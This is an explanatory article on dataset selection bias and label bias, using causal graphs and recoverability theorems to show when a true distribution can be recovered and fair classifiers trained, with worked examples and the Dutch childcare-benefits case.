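# Dataset bias as a hidden selection process: recovering the true distribution and training better classifiers

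## What does it mean to call a dataset a selected sample?

Selection bias is the distortion that occurs when the chance of entering a dataset depends on a person's characteristics. Police files cover only people whom officers dealt with, and hospital files cover only people who reached a hospital. The people left out may differ in ways that matter. A model trained on such files can be accurate about the people in them but wrong about everyone else, which becomes a problem when the model is used to make decisions about the whole population.

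Statisticians and computer scientists can treat this distortion as a process with its own causes, some of them unrecorded. If they understand the process well enough, they can sometimes reverse it and work out what the population looks like, or at least train a better classifier (a model that assigns each case to a category).

Each member of a population has features X and belongs to a group A, such as a sex or a nationality. Each also has a label Y, either positive (Y=1) or negative (Y=0), which the classifier should predict. The true distribution, P(X, A, Y), gives the share of the target population with each combination of features, group and label. The selection variable S is 1 for members who enter the dataset and 0 for the rest. The observed distribution, P(X, A, Y | S=1), gives the corresponding shares among those who entered, where the vertical bar means "given that". The selection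 probability is the chance that a member with particular characteristics enters the dataset.

If everyone is equally likely to be selected, the dataset has the same distribution as the population. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu and Sabri, 2022) defines selection bias as selection that depends on a person's attributes instead of on random choice.

The "true" distribution is the distribution of the target population, which somebody has to choose. For example, a complete list of applicants for a benefit is the whole population if the question is about applicants, but a selected sample if the question is about parents. The true distribution may also be unfair. *How to be fair* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) assumes an underlying fair world, in which some standard of equality between groups holds, and treats the data as a distorted picture of it. The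 definitions above don't need that assumption.

### A small example

Suppose two groups, a0 and a1, each have 1,000 people, half of them positive. The only feature is a score, which is high for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. So in each group, 500 people have a high score, and 400 of them are positive.

The Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier for a given distribution. With two labels, and with both kinds of mistake counted equally, it predicts "positive" whenever the probability of a positive label is at least one half. Here it accepts everyone with a high score and rejects everyone with a low one, which is right for 80% of people in each group.

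Suppose a selection process determines who in this population enters the dataset. Everyone in a1 enters. In a0, every negative enters but only 20% of the positives do. The table shows the effect on a0.

| Score in a0 | Positives, population | Negatives, population | Share positive, population | Positives, sample | Negatives, sample | Share positive, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 100 | 0.44 |
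| Low | 100 | 400 | 0.20 | 20 | 400 | 0.05 |

In the sample, 80 of the 180 high scorers in a0 are positive. That is less than half, so a classifier trained on the sample with a threshold of 0.5 rejects everyone in a0. It is right about the 500 negatives and wrong about the 500 positives, so its accuracy in a0 falls from 80% to 50%.

The usual test, measuring accuracy on a part of the dataset that was set aside, would not catch this. In the a0 sample, it would favour the harmful classifier, because rejecting everyone is right for 500 of 600 people (83%), while the correct rule is right for only 480 (80%).

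More data of the same kind does not help either. Ten times as many people, passing through the same process, would leave 800 positives and 1,000 negatives among the high scorers of a0, and the share would still be 0.44. Luck might push a small sample's share above one half, to the correct side, but a very large sample's share would almost certainly stay near the wrong value.

Hiding the group from the classifier would solve the problem in this example. In the pooled sample, 480 of the 680 high scorers are positive, a share of 0.71, so the classifier would accept high scorers from both groups. But this works only because the records of a1 are intact and numerous enough to outweigh those of a0, and because the score means the same thing in both groups. With real data, other features such as a postcode or a first language often reveal the group anyway.

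The damage follows a simple rule, which is easiest to state in odds, the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. For high scorers in a0 the true odds are 400/100 = 4, and the odds in the sample are 80/100 = 0.8. For low scorers the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.05. Selection has multiplied both by 0.2. Favier and colleagues prove that this holds in general, for every value x of the features, provided that selection depends only on the group and the label:

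P(Y=1 | x, a, S=1) / P(Y=0 | x, a, S=1) = r × P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(Y=0 | x, a)

Here r is the selection probability of the group's positives divided by that of its negatives, P(S=1 | Y=1, a) / P(S=1 | Y=0, a), which is 0.2/1 = 0.2 for a0 and 1 for a1. The proof uses Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a label in the sample equals its probability in the population, times the selection probability for that label and group, divided by P(S=1 | x, a). This divisor is the same for both labels, so it cancels when we divide the positive case by the negative one.

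The proviso is an instance of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is fixed, learning one gives no further information about the other. In the example, S is independent of the score given the group and the label, because the process keeps one in five positives from group a0 regardless of their scores.

The formula also shows that having few records from a group does not by itself bias this kind of classifier. If the process had dropped 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives in a0, r would be 1. The group would shrink to 200 people and the estimates would be noisier, but the share of positives among high scorers would still be about 0.80. The bias comes from losing positives and negatives at different rates, and someone who knew r could divide it out.

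### Missing records and wrong labels

Label bias is a different fault, in which every record stays and some of the labels change, at rates that differ between groups. Favier and colleagues model it with a latent variable, meaning a variable that belongs to the model although nobody ever recorded it. Call it U, and let U be 1 if the process has flipped a person's label and 0 if it has not. When the chance of a flip depends only on the true label and the group, the probability of a positive label in the data is a weighted sum:

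P(recorded label = 1 | x, a) = P(U=0 | Y=1, a) × P(Y=1 | x, a) + P(U=1 | Y=0, a) × P(Y=0 | x, a)

Suppose the process relabels 80% of the positives in a0 as negative instead of dropping them. All 1,000 people remain, and 80 of the 500 high scorers have a positive label. That share is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.44 under selection. A classifier trained on these labels also rejects all of a0. But label bias doesn't change the features, so half of a0 still has a high score, whereas under selection only 180 of 600 people (30%) do. Outside data on how scores are distributed in the population, such as a census, could therefore help distinguish label bias from selection.

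A well-known case of label bias comes from American health care. As Favier and colleagues recount it, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that assigned patients a level of risk, and found that Black patients were on average sicker than white patients at the same level. The algorithm used health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The trouble did not come from missing patients. The records were there, with a label that understated how ill some of them were. (Cost is an amount of money and not a yes-or-no label, so the flipping model is a simplification. It fits if one thinks of patients as counting or not counting as high-need.)

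Favier and colleagues illustrate selection with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits staff would check by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, and some families lost their homes.

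According to Favier and colleagues, the model was trained on the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), the tax administration's register of fraud signals, which relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were quicker to report a foreigner who cheated than a Dutch person who did the same, fraudulent foreigners had a higher selection probability than fraudulent Dutch nationals, and a model would learn to predict fraud more often for foreigners. Favier and colleagues consider this plausible but do not measure it.

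The register, FSV, fits the definition of a selected sample. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, reports that the benefits office entered 9,084 citizens in FSV between 2014 and 2019, and confirms that the office logged citizens' tips as fraud signals. But FSV was not the model's main source of training data. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 8 December, the office used cases from FSV's forerunner only when it built the model in 2013, and staff had already checked and corrected those cases. Later examples came from applications that staff had checked by hand. FSV still influenced the training data indirectly, because about half of the people in it were also on a supervision list. The office checked every application from people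 on that list and used the verdicts to train the model.

In this case, S=1 meant roughly that an official had checked the application, and the model influenced which applications were checked. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 26 November, the state secretary explained that the training examples came to include applications the model had selected, and that over the years staff also assessed some applications chosen at random. The people the model selected were quite unlike the population. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 21% of the selected childcare applicants had no Dutch nationality, against 4% of all recipients. The selected applicants had an average income of €14,948, against €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, against 86%.

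These gaps show that the checks were spread very unevenly, but they do not prove that the model learned something false. If the choice of whom to check had depended only on characteristics that the model also used, the share of faulty applications among checked people would have matched the share among all applicants with the same characteristics. The checked sample becomes misleading when the choice also depends on the fault itself, as it may when a neighbour with inside knowledge sends in a tip.

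The nationality indicator lost weight over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and the office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. This may be a sign that the early sample had too few correct applications from foreigners. It could also reflect a real fall in errors, and Ministerie van Financiën mentions that better help for applicants, including help in other languages, may have contributed.

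The Dutch labels were unreliable too. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that until October 2019, staff could treat a whole application as unjustified because some information was missing or because a parent had not paid a small part of the required contribution. The model learned from those verdicts. A later government review, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found no sign that staff handled applications selected by the model more harshly than those from other checks, but the reviewers compared procedures and did not judge whether individual verdicts were correct. The case therefore combines selection bias and label bias, and a method that assumes only selection bias would treat every verdict as correct.

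### Causal graphs and colliders

Researchers usually draw such processes as a causal graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Selection has its own point, S, with arrows from whatever influences entry into the dataset. The graph can also include latent (unobserved) variables, such as the suspicion that led somebody to send a tip.

In the running example, the group A and the label Y both affect S (A → S ← Y), so S is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Fixing the value of a collider can make its causes look related even when they are not. A dataset fixes S at 1 because it contains only people who entered. In the population, group and label are independent, since half of each group is positive. In the sample, 50% of a1 is positive but only 17% of a0 (100 of 600 people), although every label is correct.

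Zhu and Sabri use a toy example of police records. Of nine people, three of the five young ones and two of the four old ones are high-risk, so age makes little difference. The police data contain only six of the nine, including three young people, who are all high-risk, and three old people, of whom only one is. A classifier trained on these six would treat youth as a strong sign of high risk.

We cannot tell from the records alone that this has happened. The same 1,600 records as in the running example could come from a different population in which a0 really does consist of 600 people, 100 of them positive, with the same scores as in the sample, and in which everyone enters the dataset. But rejecting all of a0 would then be the most accurate rule. To tell the two cases apart, we need knowledge from outside the dataset about how people came to be in it.

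## How does a causal model represent the selection process?

To use outside knowledge of how people entered a dataset, we first have to write it down in a form that allows calculation, usually a structural causal model. *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2019) defines this model by four parts: unmeasured background variables, the measured variables, a function for each measured variable that sets its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the chance in the model comes from the background variables, because once they have values, the functions determine everything else.

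The running example, with its two groups of 1,000 people, needs four functions. Let U_A and U_Y be fair coin flips, and let U_X and U_S be random numbers between 0 and 1, all independent.

- A is a0 or a1, depending on U_A.
- Y is 1 or 0, depending on U_Y.
- X is high if Y=1 and U_X is below 0.8, or if Y=0 and U_X is below 0.2. Otherwise it is low.
- S is 0 if A=a0, Y=1 and U_S is above 0.2. Otherwise it is 1.

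The causal graph shows only which variables affect which, through the arrows Y → X, A → S and Y → S. The parents of S, the variables with an arrow into it, are the causes of entry into the dataset. If the dataset were a random sample, S would have no parents among the other variables.

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes how a causal model with selection generates a dataset. A computer draws values for the background variables, computes A, Y, X and S from them, and keeps the record only if S=1. It repeats this until it has enough records. The records it keeps follow the observed distribution, while all the records it drew, including the discarded ones, follow the true distribution.

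A causal model also predicts the effects of interventions. To model an intervention that fixes a variable's value, we replace its function with that value and recompute the other variables. For example, giving everyone a high score would not change their labels, because the arrow runs from the label to the score.

### What the arrows into S distort

The table shows how different selection processes affect group a0, which has 500 high scorers (400 of them positive) and 500 low scorers (100 of them positive). The last two columns give the factor by which selection multiplies the odds of a positive label.

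| Causes of entry | Who enters from a0 | Share positive, high score | Share positive, low score | Factor, high score | Factor, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| X | All high scorers, 20% of low scorers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| A and Y | All negatives, 20% of positives | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| U, which also affects Y | Everyone with U=1, 20% of those with U=0 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
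| X and Y | All negatives, all low-scoring positives, 5% of high-scoring positives | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 |

When only the score affects entry, the sample has too many high scorers, and 70% of it is positive instead of 50%. But among people with the same score, the share of positives is correct. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. A flexible classifier with enough data still learns the right rule, but a rigid one that cannot fit every score equally well will fit the over-represented scores best.

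When the group and the label affect entry, as in the running example, the factor is the same at every score, so the ranking within the group doesn't change. High scorers are still more likely to be positive than low scorers. The distribution of scores among positives doesn't change either, and 80% of them still have a high score.

The row with U uses a slightly different population. U is an unrecorded fact about a person, such as something only a neighbour knows, and half the people at each score have U=1. Among high scorers, 90% of those with U=1 and 70% of those with U=0 are positive. Among low scorers, the rates are 30% and 10%. The overall positive shares are still 0.80 and 0.20, but the sample overstates both, by factors that differ between scores. No single r would correct this, and nobody can compute the factors from the records because U is not in them.

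In this case the score and U both affect the label. Suppose instead that U affects the label and the label affects the score. Then, once we know a person's label, the score gives no further information about U or selection, so a single factor for the group is enough again. To determine what selection distorts, we therefore need to know both the causes of entry and how they relate to the features and the label.

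When both the score and the label affect entry, even the ranking can fail. In the last row of the table, only 20 of the 400 high-scoring positives enter, alongside 100 high-scoring negatives. The share of positives among high scorers drops to 0.17, below the 0.20 among low scorers, so the ranking is reversed. Selection has distorted both the share of positives at a given score and the distribution of scores among positives.

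### A dependence that selection creates

Selection on a collider linked group and label in the running example. In a starker example from Chen and colleagues, a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start.

Suppose that, of 1,000 cars, 10% have a flat battery and 10% have a faulty starter, independently. Then 90 cars have only a flat battery, 90 have only a faulty starter and 10 have both. A mechanic who sees only cars with at least one fault sees these 190. Among them, 10% of the 100 cars with a flat battery also have a faulty starter, compared with all 90 of the cars with a charged battery. In the whole population, the rate is 10% for both groups. The battery does not affect the starter, and nothing affects both, so the two faults are correlated among the mechanic's cars only because the working cars are left out.

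This was a problem for researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer causal graphs from dependences in data. Cooper's *Causal Discovery from Data in the Presence of Selection Bias* (1995) showed that selection can hinder causal discovery and can sometimes be detected in observational data. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (1995), by Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, gave a procedure that allows for both hidden causes and selection. Under certain conditions on the dependences in the data, the procedure can be used to infer reliably that one variable affects another, or that it does not.

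Detecting selection requires several variables. Suppose four variables form a ring in which each is related to its two neighbours, and opposite variables are independent once we know the other two. Selection can produce this pattern in a graph without feedback loops, but hidden common causes alone cannot. The running example has only a group, a label and a score, which usually provide no such clue. In *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) were more pessimistic than Cooper, writing that selection bias can hardly be detected in any kind of study and that randomized experiments do not remove it. Randomizing who gets a treatment does not control whose results end up in the data.

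Cooper returned to the subject in *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection* (2000), using the example of a robot that can sample only the terrain it can reach. Lenders have a similar problem. They find out whether a loan is repaid only if they grant it, but they want a scoring model that works for all applicants. Estimating how the rejected applicants would have behaved is called reject inference.

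*A Bayesian network framework for reject inference* (Smith and Elkan, 2004) represents the selection process with a Bayesian network, a causal-style graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents. The lender's decision can be one more node, with a table giving each kind of applicant's chance of acceptance. The later *Using Bayesian networks to perform reject inference* reports that Bayesian networks outperform standard reject-inference methods. Any such comparison has to be made without knowing how most rejected applicants would have repaid.

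### Removing the selection node

To draw S with its parents, we must know what caused entry into the dataset, which is often unknown. Hidden causes pose a similar problem, and the standard solution is marginalization. We substitute the hidden variable's function into the functions of the variables it affects, then drop the hidden variable. If it affected two remaining variables, the graph gets a two-headed arrow (↔) between them.

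As Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues explain, statisticians condition on selection variables, since every record has S=1, but marginalize out latent variables, which means averaging over their possible values. If we instead marginalized out the failed start in the mechanic's example, the battery and the starter would be independent in the model, which is true of all cars but not of the cars in the garage.

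Chen and colleagues define a conditioning operation that turns a model with a selection node into one without it. It has three steps:

1. Merge the background variables that become dependent once S=1.
2. Replace their probabilities with the probabilities among selected cases.
3. Substitute the function for S wherever S appears, and remove S.

The mechanic's model combines the states of the battery and the starter into one background variable. Its three possible values are that only the battery is flat (47% of the cars), only the starter is faulty (47%), or both (5%). This model does not include the earlier failed start, but its predictions are right for the mechanic's cars. Charging every battery would get 90 of the 190 cars running, or 47%, whereas the model of all cars would predict that 90% would run.

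In the running example, the operation merges U_A, U_Y and U_S into one variable that sets the group and the label together, in the proportions found in the 1,600 records: 100 positives and 500 negatives in a0, and 500 of each in a1. The score's function does not change, because the score does not affect entry. The new graph is A ↔ Y → X.

Chen and colleagues prove that the new model has the same distribution as the selected data. It also gives the right answer for any intervention on a variable that does not affect selection, directly or indirectly. Standard causal inference tools therefore still work, including back-door adjustment, which compares people with the same relevant background characteristics and then averages over those characteristics. The answers apply to the selected people, not the whole population.

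The main caveat is that when an intervention changes a cause of selection, its effect on the dataset depends on whether it comes before or after selection. Suppose a positive label in the running example means that a person has a certain skill, and a training programme gives everyone that skill. If the programme comes before selection, all 1,000 people in a0 are positive, and the 200 of them who enter the dataset make up 17% of its 1,200 people. If the programme comes after selection, the dataset contains the same 1,600 people as before, and 37.5% of them are in a0.

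The conditioned model gives the second answer: what would have happened to the people who were selected. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, no ordinary structural causal model can give the answer for interventions made before selection. They recommend marking the causes of selection in the graph and not modelling interventions on them.

### What a two-headed arrow can mean

A two-headed arrow between two variables usually stands for confounding, meaning that an unrecorded variable affects both. After conditioning, it can also stand for selection, or for a mixture of the two. Chen and colleagues use this to extend the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. They add the possibility that the data come from a selected sample.

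This is convenient when nobody knows why two variables are related and the question concerns only the people in the dataset. It is less helpful for recovering the true distribution. If a hidden common cause links group and label, the link also exists in the population, and a classifier may use it to make accurate predictions, whereas a link created by selection disappears outside the dataset. The conditioned graph, A ↔ Y → X, is the same in both cases, so to recover the true distribution we have to keep S in the graph and make assumptions about its causes, as the theorems on recoverability do.

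People often know the graph but not the functions, so Chen and colleagues also give a version of the operation that uses only the graph. It adds a two-headed arrow between every pair of variables that affect S, and between any others already joined to those by two-headed arrows. Some of these arrows may be unnecessary. Suppose one filter drops half of a0 at random and a separate filter drops half of all positives. In the sample, a third of each group is positive, so group and label are still independent, but the graph-only version would connect them. An arrow in the resulting graph therefore shows only that a link is possible, though a missing arrow is still informative.

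### When selection makes a fair distribution unfair

Zhu, Galhotra, Sabri and Salimi give the name "data collection diagram" to a causal graph with a selection node. They use these diagrams to work out when training on selected data produces an unfair classifier, even though training on the true distribution would have produced a fair one.

The standard of fairness here is conditional statistical parity. Some attributes, such as past convictions in policing, are "admissible", meaning that a decision-maker may legitimately use them. Among people with the same admissible attributes, each group should receive positive predictions at the same rate. If there are no admissible attributes, this is demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. A distribution counts as fair if every classifier that approaches the Bayes classifier as the data grow ends up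 fair.

Zhu and colleagues prove that selection makes a fair distribution unfair when two conditions both hold:

- The label affects selection (Y → S).
- Either the group affects selection (A → S), or selection depends on some other non-admissible feature that is related to the group even among people with the same admissible attributes.

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the Markov boundary of the label Y, a set of variables that, once known, leaves no other variable useful for predicting Y. In a causal graph, the boundary consists of the causes of Y, the effects of Y, and the other causes of those effects. An arrow from Y to S makes S an effect of Y, so the other causes of S join the boundary. If the group is one of these causes, or is related to one of them, it can help a classifier trained on the sample to predict Y.

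Both conditions hold in the running example. The Bayes classifier for the true distribution accepts half of each group, but a classifier trained on the sample accepts half of a1 and nobody in a0.

If we remove the arrow from A to S, so that only 20% of the positives in each group enter the dataset, 44% of the high scorers selected from each group are positive, so the classifier rejects everyone. This satisfies demographic parity, but accuracy falls from 80% to 50% in both groups, so we can't use the conditions to tell whether selection harms accuracy. If we instead remove the arrow from Y to S, so that a random 20% of a0 enters, the classifier stays fair and accurate.

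When these conditions hold, selection can harm a classifier that only answers yes or no, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose half of the positives in a0 enter instead of 20%. Both arrows are still there, but 200 of the 300 high scorers in a0 are positive, or 0.67, so the classifier still accepts them. It starts rejecting them only when fewer than 25% of the positives enter, because the odds in the selected data then fall from their true value of 4 to below 1. A model that reports probabilities would be affected earlier, since it would give high scorers 0.67 in a0 and 0.80 in a1.

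The selection probabilities also affect how easy the problem is to spot. Zhu and colleagues simulated selection on data about income, law-school exams and mortgages, using the same diagram but different selection probabilities in two scenarios. In one, the selected data looked about as unfair as the population. In the other, it looked much fairer, so someone who checked fairness only on the training data would have found little to correct.

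The theorem also affects the choice of correction method. If the true distribution is fair and selection alone causes the unfairness, the label must have influenced entry into the dataset. Most machine-learning methods for selection bias assume covariate shift, meaning that entry does not depend on the label once we know the features. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot fix this unfairness.

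That conclusion depends on the classifier having access to the relevant variables, as an example about drug use from Zhu and colleagues shows. In their graph, a person's postcode affects their income, education and job, which in turn affect drug use. Race and postcode both affect certain sociocultural traits, and the police are more likely to record people with particular traits and postcodes. Race and drug use are independent in the population but related in the police data. A classifier given people's income, education and job does not need race, because only those three variables affect drug use directly. But if the data include neither those variables nor postcode, race helps to predict drug use in the sample, even though drug use has no effect on who gets recorded.

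## When can the true distribution be recovered from selected data?

A quantity is recoverable if the selected data and the causal graph together leave only one possible value for it. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) turns this idea into a test. The quantity is recoverable if it has the same value in any two populations that fit the graph and would produce the same observed distribution. Finding two such populations with different values proves that it is not recoverable, because the selected data could have come from either one.

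### Two populations, one dataset

As noted earlier, the records of group a0 in the running example fit two such populations. The table compares them.

| Group a0 | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in the population | 500 | 100 |
| Negatives in the population | 500 | 500 |
| Share of positives who enter | 20% | 100% |
| Share of negatives who enter | 100% | 100% |
| High scorers in the dataset | 80 positive, 100 negative | 80 positive, 100 negative |
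| Low scorers in the dataset | 20 positive, 400 negative | 20 positive, 400 negative |
| True share positive among high scorers | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Both populations fit a graph with arrows from the label to the score and from the label to S, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. So we cannot tell from the graph which population is the real one.

Assuming that group and label are independent in the population isn't enough by itself to recover the true distribution. If we also assume that a1 entered in full, Population 2 is impossible, because half of a1 is positive in the dataset. Without that second assumption, a0 could have 100 positives and 500 negatives, who all enter, while a1 has 500 positives, who all enter, and 2,500 negatives, of whom 20% enter. Then a sixth of each group is positive, the dataset contains the same 1,600 records as before, and the true share among high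 scorers is 0.44 in both groups.

The selected data still show how strongly the score is related to the label, though not how common positive labels are. In both populations, the odds of a positive label are 16 times as high for high scorers as for low scorers. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this ratio can be recovered when selection depends only on the label. This is why epidemiologists can learn from case-control studies, which deliberately recruit many people with a disease and compare them with people without it.

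### The theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that P(Y | X) is recoverable from selected data alone exactly when Y is independent of S given X in the causal graph. X is the set of variables the classifier uses, which may include the group.

We can check this condition by looking at the paths between Y and S. A path is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing X blocks a path in either of these cases:

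- The path contains a variable in X that is not a collider on that path.
- The path contains a collider that is not in X, and none of the collider's effects are in X.

If X blocks every path, Y and S are independent given X. This test is called d-separation.

When only the score affects entry into the dataset, the path is Y → X → S, and conditioning on the score blocks it, so P(Y | X) is recoverable. When the label affects entry directly, the path Y → S has no variable between the label and entry to condition on, so no choice of features makes P(Y | X) recoverable. When an unrecorded fact U affects both the label and entry, the path Y ← U → S stays open because U is not among the predictors.

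One direction of the proof takes a single line. If Y and S are independent given X, then by definition

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, S=1)

and the right-hand side is the share we can read from the dataset.

Proving the other direction requires a pair of populations like the one in the table for every graph that fails the test. Bareinboim and colleagues start with a model that has selection, then build a second model with no arrows into S, whose true distribution equals the first model's observed distribution. The two models therefore produce the same data, and the remaining step is to find parameter values for which their P(Y | X) differs.

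If the label affects S directly, it is easy to make the two models differ in P(Y | X). Let half of the population be positive regardless of X, and let α and β be the selection probabilities of positives and negatives. Then P(Y=1 | X) is 1/2 in the first model and α/(α+β) in the second, so the models differ whenever α ≠ β. In the running example, α = 0.2 and β = 1, so the second model gives 1/6, which is the share of positives among the 600 records from a0.

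If the label affects S through a chain of other variables, the disagreement shrinks with each extra link but never reaches zero in a finite graph. If the path runs through a common cause, reversing some arrows gives an equivalent model with a chain. For the remaining case, a path through a collider in X, the proof gives specific numbers.

Even when the true distribution is not recoverable, the estimate from the dataset can be right. It would be right if positives and negatives entered the dataset at the same rate, but we could not tell from the graph and the data whether they did.

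If we have only selected data, the theorem implies that either the uncorrected estimate is already right or no method can reliably fix it without further information or assumptions. Such assumptions might concern the shape of the distributions, or a variable that is related to the label but not to selection. The test also depends on having the right graph, and Bareinboim and colleagues admit that this is a lot to expect a scientist to know.

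Even when P(Y | X) is recoverable, the rest of the true distribution may not be. For example, if the score affects who enters the dataset, you cannot tell from the data how many people in the population have high scores. This matters for methods that need P(X), such as some algorithms for training fair classifiers. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) concludes that for typical datasets from fully automated decisions, changing the estimator cannot fix such an algorithm.

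### Choosing predictors

Adding a feature can make a recoverable quantity unrecoverable. Suppose a health agency wants to predict chronic illness in a population of 400 people, and its dataset includes everyone who lives in the city and 20% of people in the countryside.

| Home | Chronically ill | Has a job | Population | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| City | No | Yes | 100 | 100 |
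| Countryside | Yes | No | 100 | 20 |
| Countryside | No | Yes | 100 | 20 |

Half of the people in the dataset are ill (120 of 240), which is also the true rate. But among people with a job, the rate in the dataset is 0.45 (100 of 220), while the true rate is 0.33 (100 of 300).

The graph is illness → job ← home → S. Job is a collider, so it blocks the path between illness and selection until the agency uses it as a predictor. Among people with a job, those who live in the countryside are all healthy, and the dataset contains too few of them.

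Adding home as a predictor blocks the path again. In both the dataset and the population, half of the job holders in the city are ill and none of those in the countryside are. The agency could also drop the job variable, but then it would predict the same risk for everyone.

If the group affects entry into the data and is related to the label among people with the same features, a classifier also has to include the group, or something that stands in for it, to be right about the population. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that the best model for the selected data is also best for the population if its predictors d-separate selection (S) from the label (Y).

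### Adding unbiased data

Sometimes the agency can't use home as a predictor, perhaps because it won't know where future patients live. It can still recover the illness rate among job holders if another source, such as a census, shows where job holders in the whole population live.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let C be a set of variables that the dataset contains alongside X and Y, and that an unbiased source contains alongside X. If Y is independent of S given X and C, then

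P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c, S=1) × P(c | X)

where the sum runs over all the values c of C. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the unbiased source. To prove it, we write P(Y | X) as an average over the values of C, then add S=1 to the first factor, which the independence allows.

In the dataset, job holders have an illness rate of 0.5 in the city and 0 in the countryside. The census shows that two thirds of job holders live in the city. The formula gives 0.5 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 0.33, the true rate. The uncorrected estimate was too high because 91% of the job holders in the dataset live in the city.

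In this example, home separates S from both illness and job. A further result then recovers the joint distribution of illness and job, and the agency needs only the share of the population that lives in the city:

P(X, Y) = Σ_c P(X, Y | c, S=1) × P(c)

The external data can also concern the label. In the running example, selection does not distort the scores of positives and negatives within a group, so the dataset gives the right shares of high scorers in a0, 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. If a survey shows that half of a0 is positive, Bayes' theorem gives the share of positives among high scorers:

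(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

If the survey shows that a sixth of a0 is positive, the same calculation gives 0.44. So one number per group, the share that is positive, is enough to tell the two populations apart. With the group sizes as well, we can recover the whole true distribution, P(X, A, Y).

Bareinboim and colleagues show that we can check whether a suitable C exists with one test, instead of trying every combination of variables. We take all the variables available in both sources that are direct or indirect causes of X, Y or S. If this set and X together do not separate Y from S, no other set of the available variables will. C need not include the causes of selection, which may be hard to measure in the population, as long as C and X together block the paths between Y and S. However, Bareinboim and colleagues do not prove that P(Y | X) is unrecoverable whenever no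 suitable C exists.

### The overlap condition

All of these results require every relevant type of person to have some chance of entering the dataset, a condition called overlap or positivity. For the P(Y | X) formula, each combination of X and C that occurs in the population must have a selection probability above zero.

Suppose the agency's dataset contained nobody from the countryside. The graph would be the same, and illness would still be independent of selection given job and home. But the agency could not estimate the illness rate for job holders in the countryside, who make up a third of all job holders. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rate for all job holders could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67.

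Overlap can fail unnoticed, because a dataset with no records of a certain type of person looks the same whether such people don't exist or never enter the dataset. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the population. Overlap can also hold in theory but help little in practice. If only one in 10,000 people from the countryside enters the dataset, the estimate for everyone else in the countryside depends on only a few records.

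### Which fairness measurements carry over

Developers often check a model's fairness by measuring its performance separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation). If the test records come from the same selection process as the training records, only some of these measurements hold for the population.

Consider the rule that accepts everyone with a high score. The table shows three measurements for a0: in the population, in the running example's sample (all negatives and 20% of positives), and in a sample of all high scorers and 20% of low scorers.

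| Measurement in a0 | Population | Selection on group and label | Selection on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives whom the rule accepts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Share of negatives whom the rule accepts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Share of accepted people who are positive | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When selection depends on group and label, we can trust error rates among people with the same label. When selection depends on the score, we can trust the share of positives among people with the same score. A developer who compares groups without knowing how the records were selected may therefore find a gap that doesn't exist in the population, or miss one that does.

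Pfohl and colleagues work out the consequences for models that report a probability, which they call a risk score. A model is calibrated for a group if its scores match the group's actual rates, so that 70% of members with a score of 0.7 are positive. It satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score have the same chance of being positive in every group. The table gives their results for the best possible model of the selected data that uses both the features and the group.

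| Selection depends on | Calibrated for each group in the population | Sufficiency in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Label only | No | Yes |
| Label and also features or group | Not in general | Not in general |

They checked these results in simulations, training models on 50,000 selected records and testing them on 20,000 records from the full population. In one simulation, 80% of positives and 40% of negatives from each group entered the selected data, which doubled the odds of a positive label in both groups. The scores were therefore too high by the same amount in both groups for people with the same true chance. For example, a true chance of 0.50 gave a score of about 0.67.

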